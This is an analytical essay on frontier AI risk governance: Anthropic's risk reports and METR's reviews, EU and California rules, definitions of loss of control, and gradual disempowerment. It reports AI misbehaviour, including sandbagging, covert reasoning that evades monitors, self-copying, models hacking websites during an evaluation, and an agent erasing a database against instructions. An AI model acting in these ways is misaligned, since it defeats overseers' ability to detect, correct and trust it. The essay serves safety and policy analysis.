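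Some of these pathways are hard to measure. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging by looking for kinds of research at which its model did unusually badly. It also rated monitoring as a weak obstacle, because a model might do slightly worse work without writing down a reason. It relied mainly on the indirect argument that sandbagging would have to be very frequent to cause a catastrophe, and that it had found no sign in its assessment of the model of goals that would produce so much of it. It also estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment, since people still took part in all the critical work.

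So Anthropic does not drop a pathway merely because it lacks a direct test. But every pathway starts with something going wrong in the model's behaviour. For the last one, sabotage of government decisions, Anthropic argues that a model would have to slant information across many conversations with officials and their advisers, that its tests found no tendency to do so, and that governments are slow to adopt new technology. If ministers stopped questioning the advice of a model that had no agenda, they could lose much of their influence over policy without any sabotage, and tests of the model's goals would not detect that risk.

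Anthropic acknowledged that its list was incomplete, writing under the heading "Other pathways" that "we don't believe the space of such risks is deeply understood". It declined to argue that its "limited taxonomy of risks is sufficient". It made the narrower claim that the eight pathways, together with unlisted ones that involve similar risk factors and respond to similar safeguards, "collectively cover the vast majority of relevant risk".

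This wording covers more than the list does. If a model stole an employee's password to alter an experiment, that exact route might not be on the list, but the same audits and monitors would apply. The claim is much less helpful for harms those safeguards could not prevent, and Anthropic gives no evidence in the passage for how much of the risk is of that kind. "Vast majority" is a judgement about the size of something the company has just described as poorly understood. The wording is still more candid than listing eight pathways and letting readers assume there are no others.

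### The argument in the August report

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, appeared on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July. It renames the sabotage threat model "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and organises its case around eight numbered claims. The argument centres on Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally.

Anthropic now defined misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation". A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's document on how the model should behave). Nobody can fully observe what happens inside the model, and fully understanding a computation may require tools that do not exist yet. The definition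 includes misalignment even if Anthropic's tests cannot detect it.

The definition is narrower in one respect. In February Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but Mowshowitz reads the August threat model as excluding sloppy code and honest errors. He objects that much of the harm in the events leading up to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, including damage to the training process, was incidental.

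#### Splitting up the expected harm

Anthropic divides the expected harm from misalignment into three parts. Covered risk comes through the pathways it has listed, which are much the same eight as before. Uncovered risk comes through any other pathway. The third part is risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, where a person or an AI system has made a model misaligned, for example by poisoning its training data.

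Anthropic then divides covered risk by the kind of misalignment behind it. Known misalignment is misalignment that the company already has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the calculation is:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

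The eight claims give estimates for this sum in words. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports several of the other claims, which are set out in the table.

| Part of the risk | Anthropic's claim about its size | Anthropic's claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm (Claim 5) |
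| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Severe cases are very unlikely (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm from severe cases is low (Claim 4) | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm (Claim 5) |
| Harm through unlisted pathways | Threat modelling is sufficient (Claim 7) | None |
| Deliberately engineered misalignment | Risk is low (Claim 8) | None |

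Mowshowitz accepts the split as an accounting identity but doubts that it is useful, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. He also points out a problem with Claim 6. If a model were pervasively misaligned and Anthropic didn't know it, the company's tests would already have failed. The chance that safeguards stop the harm has to be estimated for that situation, and it is probably much lower than in ordinary conditions.

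#### Claim 1 and covert capabilities

A model with strong covert capabilities could pursue an aim without revealing it in its written reasoning or its actions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's evidence against this is that its models do badly on tests of their ability to reason secretly, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and misbehave selectively.

In one such test, described in the February report, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 mathematics problems and made it answer without writing out any steps. It could solve about half of the problems that take a person 2.4 minutes. When the prompt repeated each problem, it could solve about half of those that take 3.3 minutes. The model had done much better on a public mathematics competition, but Anthropic attributed that score to leaked benchmark material. A model that can do only a few minutes' worth of human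 reasoning without writing it out would presumably have trouble planning complicated sabotage that way.

Most of the later claims depend on Claim 1, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if it were false. Anthropic cites its alignment assessment as evidence that unknown pervasive misalignment is unlikely, but a clean assessment is weaker evidence if the model can hide its misalignment. Anthropic also expects safeguards to mitigate harm, partly because a model planning something complicated would have to think about it at length, and monitors would catch some of that thinking. Both arguments would be weaker if the model could plan covertly.

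It also lists, as the first limitation of its argument, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it estimates. The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests, and a model that was good at concealment might conceal its ability in those tests too. Poor scores are still evidence, because a capable model would need to recognise each test and underperform convincingly every time, but they become weaker evidence as models improve.

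Another, more ordinary reason for doubt is that incidents can go unnoticed without the models needing any covert ability. Anthropic disclosed that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Mowshowitz stresses that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

#### Claim 7 and the unlisted pathways

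Claim 7 in the August report, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is Anthropic's completeness claim. It is worded more strongly than the one in February, when Anthropic expressly declined to argue that its taxonomy was sufficient. Anthropic argues for Claim 7 in about two pages, compared with about twelve for the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

According to Mowshowitz, Claim 7 rests largely on the idea that the listed pathways are the clearest or strongest forms of the danger, so safeguards that can handle them can probably handle the rest. This is reasonable when the unlisted pathways are variations on the listed ones. For example, a monitor that would detect a model copying itself to an outside server might well detect it copying something else.

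Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic relies too heavily on its list of eight pathways. He compares the list to test data, which are informative about a trained model only if researchers kept them out of its training. Anthropic knew the pathways in advance and considered how to block each one, so its success with them is a poor guide to how it would handle a pathway it hadn't anticipated. A fairer check would have outsiders propose new pathways after Anthropic had finalized its safeguards, and count how many the safeguards would stop. This check would still depend on the outsiders' imagination, but it could at least show that the safeguards were inadequate.

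Anthropic names three limitations besides covert capabilities. Models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. All four are doubts about whether Anthropic has judged its models correctly, and none covers the possibility that a well-behaved model contributes to harm through the way people use it.

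A separate section covers what falls outside the argument's scope. The main exclusion is misalignment in models Anthropic has yet to build. Anthropic assesses only its present models, including Model 2, but it does consider how a misaligned model today could corrupt a later one. Mowshowitz would have liked a forecast of future risk but mostly accepts the choice because the document is already long.

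### Why the misalignment rating rose

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its claims together would support "very low" for covered risk, but chose "low" because it had become more uncertain.

Anthropic also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, because it had discovered that some of its filters had not been running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Engineers could find and count this fault, but no comparable discovery explained the rise in the misalignment rating.

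This change in the rating is evidence against the simplest version of the charge that developers discount risks they cannot measure. If Anthropic had treated a lack of evidence as a lack of risk, it would not have changed the rating as doubts about its methods grew. But it may also have had little choice, since Mowshowitz observes that Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can hardly be lower than one of its parts.

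The size of the adjustment is harder to judge. Nobody has a method for deciding how much doubt should move a rating by one step, so "low" might be too cautious or not nearly cautious enough. The doubt also concerned a threat model already in the report, and Anthropic cannot raise the rating of a risk it does not rate, however uncertain it becomes.

### Automated research after the tests saturated

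Automated research is a rare case of a risk that once had good tests but no longer does. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up work on weapons, energy or AI itself so much that one country or company gains a decisive lead, or that misaligned models end up in control of powerful new technology.

In February, Anthropic based its "very low" rating on the limits of Claude Opus 4.6's abilities. The model was at or close to saturation on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set, Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher only if it scored below 0.6, a threshold based on the test designer's judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. This did not prove that it was as good as an entry-level researcher, and automating all of Anthropic's research would take far more than that, but the test could no longer provide the reassurance Anthropic had designed it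 to give.

Anthropic therefore gave more weight to its staff's judgment. It asked 16 of them whether the model, with better tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. They said it could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These observations are sensible and cover things the tests had missed, but 16 employees make a small sample, and some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

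Staff surveyed estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent, or a doubling. Yet Anthropic's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that its models had been improving at a fairly steady exponential rate for about a year. Both estimates could be right, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power or for an experiment to finish.

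METR examined this part of the February report and published two versions of its review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence it considered, which included five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

#### Measuring the pace of progress

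By August Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is, and the company had rewritten its threshold to give more attention to how fast its models were improving. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a forum post about the August report, quotes the new standard as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

To apply it, researchers put successive models on a common scale, plot their scores against time, and compare the recent slope with an earlier one. If models used to gain ten points a year and now gain twenty, the rate of progress has doubled. This measure does not saturate as quickly as a fixed set of tasks, because researchers can add harder tasks to the scale. But they have to choose the scale and the periods to compare, and work out how much of any change is due to AI and how much to more money, people or computing power.

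Different measures can also give different impressions of the same model. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a gap that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the capabilities of a model that Anthropic built for internal work.

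In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version that METR read was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

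#### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should come before serious danger.

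METR published a wider investigation the same day. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review and said that in her reading the threshold "has already been crossed".

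The range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of two, so neither Anthropic nor a critic can prove which side of it the company is on. The answer therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If Anthropic must show that it is below two, the precautions that go with the threshold should apply. Anthropic instead gave itself the benefit of the doubt when it publicly cited a central estimate slightly below two as grounds for saying that it had not reached the threshold. That seems the wrong way round for an early-warning threshold, which is meant to prompt action before the evidence is conclusive.

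Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with one large jump, at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear when the internal models are added, so outsiders could not have reached METR's conclusion with the same confidence from published scores.

### What METR could examine

For the November investigation, Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

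That is a respectable reason, particularly when the risk is that AI development speeds up. But it means readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot check. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together. A second group of experts might have reached a different estimate, but they would need the same access to make one.

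METR had much less material when it reviewed the misalignment argument. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. The reviewers expect different terms for future work.

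Reviewers who have only the document can check whether the claims follow from one another and whether the evidence, as Anthropic describes it, is strong enough. They cannot rerun an evaluation or search the records for incidents the company missed. This matters because the argument depends so much on Claim 1. A reader can see why low covert capability would be reassuring but cannot confirm that the capability is low.

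METR has also produced its own risk report on four AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers worked at Anthropic for weeks and tested the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Such testing can answer questions that a document review cannot. It suits threats in which an agent does something forbidden that a monitor can detect or miss, but it would be hard to adapt to a slow loss of human influence, which may involve no forbidden act.

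Reviewers assessing misalignment lack more than access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that researchers have not settled on a way to measure whether more capable AI systems might work against human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. In her view, the science does not yet support talk of auditing safety claims, because companies do not yet make claims in a standard form that an auditor could show to be false. METR and Anthropic could argue about whether a number for automated research was 1.97 or slightly more than two, but nobody has proposed a comparable number for the chance that a model is hiding its aims.

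## What European and Californian law requires developers to consider

AI developers have mostly chosen their own priority risks, but rules in Europe and California now limit that choice. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that September. A slow social harm can count under the European rules if the developer decides that it qualifies, but it cannot count as a catastrophic risk under California's law, which covers only harm from a single incident.

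### The four risks every signatory must assess

The European code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers severe risks and applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through businesses that build products on the model.

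Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or worse.
- **Loss of control:** humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

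The Code requires companies to assess manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its main framework three months earlier. The Code's words "strategic" and "targeting" probably exclude unintended influence, as Google DeepMind's definition does.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes that the drafters "seesawed" on which risks counted as systemic, and that early drafts also listed the infringement of fundamental rights. The final version covers fundamental rights under a separate procedure for identifying other risks.

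### The procedure for other systemic risks

Signatories begin this procedure by listing risks that their model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They have to consider past incidents, what they know about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic risks stemming from the model.

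The Code gives examples of risks to consider for the list, and separately names many possible sources of risk. The hazards that are hardest to measure are spread across both:

| Hazard | Status in the Code |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over a model | Specified risk, which every signatory must assess |
| Concentration of power | Example of a risk to consider |
| Harm to democratic processes | Example of a risk to consider |
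| Collusion with other AI systems | Source of risk, as a tendency of the model |
| Evading human oversight | Source of risk, as an ability of the model |
| Low level of human oversight | Source of risk, as part of how people use the model |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not named |
| Value drift | Not named |

A signatory has to consider concentration of power as a possible harm in itself, but collusion only as a possible cause of other harms. For example, a developer might discuss shopping agents that together keep prices high as a risk to economic security. This approach is reasonable because collusion does damage through its effects, but it means that no signatory has to estimate how likely its models are to collude.

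A developer that puts a risk on the first list does not have to do anything more about it unless the risk also has all three features in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Speed is not one of those features, though under the Code a harm's speed and the difficulty of reversing it can strengthen the case for calling it systemic. A slow harm can therefore qualify as systemic even in its early stages, when it would fail OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable.

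Gradual disempowerment could plausibly affect the EU market and spread at scale, but it may not be specific to the most advanced models. People could lose influence because millions of offices adopt models that are already a few years old. A developer could answer that only frontier models will be able to replace people so widely, but it has little incentive to argue against its own interests. However, it must report to the AI Office how it identified risks, and the Office can object.

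Some evidence suggests that companies do not look very hard for new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from other dangerous industries. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and their frameworks tended to keep to familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. The scores are based on written commitments, so some companies may do better in practice.

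### What a signatory must do without an evaluation

The Code has no clause specific to risks that nobody can test. Signatories must carry out "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations for every systemic risk they identify, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. If the state of the art is poor, a developer can meet this duty and learn very little. The evaluations must also be reproducible and give results that hold outside the test, which would be difficult to achieve with an improvised test of how a model affects democracy.

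Several other duties do not depend on a test of the model. For each risk, the signatory must:

- gather information from sources such as published research, forecasts, expert panels and surveys of the people affected;
- describe the ways the harm could come about;
- estimate its probability and severity, if necessary in words such as "moderate";
- monitor the model after release, including its effects.

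The signatory must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The signatory may use other criteria if tiers do not suit a risk, but only for risks outside the specified four. It must therefore define measurable tiers for loss of control and manipulation even if the available tests are weak, but it may rely on judgement for concentration of power. OpenAI works in the opposite order and sets a threshold for a risk only after the risk can be measured.

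Signatories to the Code may develop or release a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable after adding a safety margin for uncertainty. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where a lack of data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". Missing evidence therefore counts against release in principle, but the developer chooses both the criteria for acceptable risk and the margin, and the Code does not specify how much larger the margin should be when there is no evaluation.

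The reporting duties may be more useful for an unmeasured hazard. A developer must tell the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, what it assumes about how people will use the model, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine its justification. If a company wrote that the risk of concentration of power was acceptable because public agencies would keep human decision-makers, regulators could later check whether the agencies had kept them. The public might not be able to check, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

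### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, contains the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

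- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose employers and public agencies hand most of their decisions to AI models over ten years. Each step is lawful and the models do what their users ask, but citizens end up with very little influence. The table shows whether the definition covers this harm.

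| Wording in SB 53 | Does the slow harm fit? |
|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risk" | Arguably, since researchers have described the harm in advance |
| "materially contribute" | Possibly, even if several developers contribute to the same harm |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Not necessarily |
| More than $1 billion in property damaged or lost | Doubtful: intangible property counts, but political influence is probably not property |
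| "arising from a single incident" | No |
| The model does one of the three listed things | No |
| Exception for "lawful activity of the federal government" | Excludes some of the harm if federal agencies are among the users |

Deleting the words "single incident" would not bring this harm into the law, because the models have committed no crime and have not evaded anyone's control. The deletion could matter more for harms caused by repeated misconduct. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability and set the casualty figure at 100. Legislators later narrowed the definition to a single incident but broadened it by lowering the casualty figure. Under the final text, models that colluded in one huge cyberattack could meet the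 definition, but models that fixed prices for years probably would not, since price-fixing is not among the listed crimes.

SB 53 also lacks the European rule that makes release depend on acceptable risk. A developer that has no test for a listed danger must still describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. But it can release the model if it reports that its evidence is weak. It does not have to report anything about a harm outside the definition, such as the one in the table.

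California's definition of catastrophic risk may also be slow to change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to three definitions concerning which models and companies the law covers, but it has no such duty for catastrophic risk. The Legislature could still amend that definition on its own initiative.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

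Both regimes cover loss of control, but only the Code defines it. SB 53 requires developers to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of the term among researchers or governments.

Stix and colleagues compare the Code with the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts. The report's definition of loss of control requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The Code has no such condition. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that erased a company's database after people had told it to change nothing. This arguably meets the Code's definition, because the users could not reliably direct the model, but it does not meet the report's,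 because they easily regained control. In California the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control, since nobody was hurt.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by "loss of control", and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate and plotted them by severity and persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the harm from continuing. The costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the latter for human extinction. They set the lower boundary for loss of control at about $1.4 billion and called anything smaller a "deviation". SB 53's property threshold of $1 billion would fall just below that boundary.

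The method works badly for slow harms. The researchers had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes of their graph, which therefore cannot show a harm that costs little at first but is very hard to reverse. They also left human disempowerment out of the study "due to its uncertain nature", and dropped 28 of the 40 scenarios because the outcomes were not concrete enough to price. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and invite others to improve on it. But a regulator who adopted their categories would be using a definition based only on scenarios that could be priced.

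The Code's definition might be broad enough to cover dependence on AI. If a hospital could no longer treat patients without its model, staff could switch the model off only by letting patients die, so it is debatable whether they would still have the "ability" to shut it down. The Code's examples suggest a narrower reading, because they concern the model's own behaviour, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. If the AI Office took the broader view, signatories would have to define measurable tiers for dependence, and nobody has shown how to do that.

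### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the European rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

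Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The question about monitoring is encouraging because it concerns the loss of a source of evidence before any particular harm has followed. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

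California's law has produced fewer results so far. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, does not have to publish its first annual summary until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes important choices the state still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. According to the report, California will also have to get better at evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choices may have effects elsewhere.

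### The case for narrow definitions

The European chapter was meant to apply to very few companies. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They urge the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities, because they fear the rules could otherwise soon apply to hundreds of models. They also mention "challenging legal constraints". A code that explains how to comply with an Act can hardly go beyond the Act's definition of systemic risk.

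California's legislators wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill, in 2024. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' assessments of internal use confidential. A narrow definition probably also made the bill easier to pass.

There is also a good legal argument for it. A company facing a fine should be able to tell in advance what the law requires. A court can count injuries and establish when a cyberattack happened, but it would struggle to decide whether a developer had misstated its share of a decline in democratic influence. If companies could face penalties for misleading statements about something so vague, their lawyers might advise them to write as little as possible about it.

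Stelling and colleagues' findings weaken this argument, because they suggest that companies' commitments remain vague despite a precise legal definition. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the researchers say it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

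Defenders of SB 53 also present it as a first step. Brookings, a think tank, describes the law as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. Singer and colleagues argue that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. Starting with transparency makes sense for cyberattacks and escaped models, which produce incidents that companies can report. But SB 53 does not require anyone to collect evidence about a harm that never produces an incident, so legislators could wait for years without learning more about it.

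Other laws may be better suited to slow harms. Competition authorities can investigate price-fixing, and labour ministries can study what happens to jobs. Both can see effects across the whole economy that no single developer can. However, they usually lack the developer's knowledge of what its next models will be able to do and how customers use its current ones. A legislature could require developers to share that information without fining them for harms that nobody can yet define.

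## Gradual disempowerment

There is a fairly detailed theory of the slow harm that California's definition leaves out. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that incremental progress in AI could make the loss of human influence effectively irreversible, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

People might still be numerous and prosperous after gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and they must permanently lack any realistic way to get it back. The paper places human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as "conceptual shorthand". The second condition is harder to check, because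 even a perfect measure of people's current influence would not show whether they could regain it after losing it.

### The premises

Institutions serve people partly because of explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues add an implicit one, which is that institutions need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and newspapers and religions need people's attention. An institution that treats people badly enough loses some of the support it needs from them. This dependence does not guarantee good treatment, since slave economies depended entirely on human labour. Their argument requires only that dependence is part of why institutions serve people, and that the explicit controls would be weaker without it.

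The next premise is that AI can replace what people contribute, including their labour and judgement. Although AI doesn't buy consumer goods, the economy can still come to depend less on household spending, because businesses can also sell to each other and to governments. For example, a mining company can supply a chipmaker that supplies a data centre, and the whole chain can grow while households buy a shrinking share of what the economy produces.

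Competition then pushes institutions to replace people with AI even if many of the people in them would rather not. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better and more cheaply will lose business to firms that don't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies this to armed forces, where commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper, and operations will become too complex for people to oversee. The paper points out that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether military AI would leave room for a person to disobey. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

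The last premise is that when people lose influence in one domain, they become less able to correct losses in the others. Voters can tax a monopoly, and a popular campaign can shame a government, because people who are losing influence in one domain still have some in another. According to Kulveit and colleagues, economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters economic and political behaviour, so declines in all three could reinforce each other. The same links could also preserve human influence, since people start with plenty of it in all three domains. The argument therefore holds only if the competitive pressure is stronger than people's efforts to resist it.

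### A state that no longer taxes wages

Imagine a democracy that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. Its loss of dependence on its citizens might go as follows:

1. Companies automate most work. Wages collapse as a share of national income and profits soar, so the government taxes profits instead. Its revenue rises, and it can afford generous payments to people who have lost their jobs.
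2. The finance ministry's priorities change. A badly educated or unhealthy population used to mean lower revenue. Now a power shortage at a data centre costs the state more than a failing school does.
3. The government also automates its own offices, and parts of the police and army. Officials who refused to carry out an order could once stop it, but there are now very few of them.
4. Citizens still vote, but they get most of their news from AI systems, and ministers get most of their advice from them. Whenever a party proposes to spend less on computing and more on people, forecasts show that companies would move abroad.
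5. A party wins an election by promising to reverse course. It finds that few people know how to run the tax office without AI, and that its revenue falls as soon as it restricts the companies that pay for everything.

Nobody in this example breaks a law, and the first step might be very popular. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states with rentier states, which live off oil or other resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Many rentier states are undemocratic, but Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that a state can become rich without relying on its taxpayers and still answer to them. However, Norway still needed people to teach, nurse, police and govern, so its example only covers a state that depends less on its citizens' taxes, not one that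 also depends less on their work.

The fourth step is probably the weakest. If voters can still remove a government, its leaders have a good reason to look after them whether or not they pay taxes. The example works only if elections constrain leaders much less once citizens have no other leverage.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

Tom Davidson argues in detail against the theory in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that a state which no longer needs its citizens' labour has less incentive to serve them. But he thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge. If developers had solved alignment, the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful, superhumanly capable assistants where their policies were heading. These few dozen people would deal with each other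 repeatedly, have AI to help them negotiate, and have strong incentives to avoid losing power themselves. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

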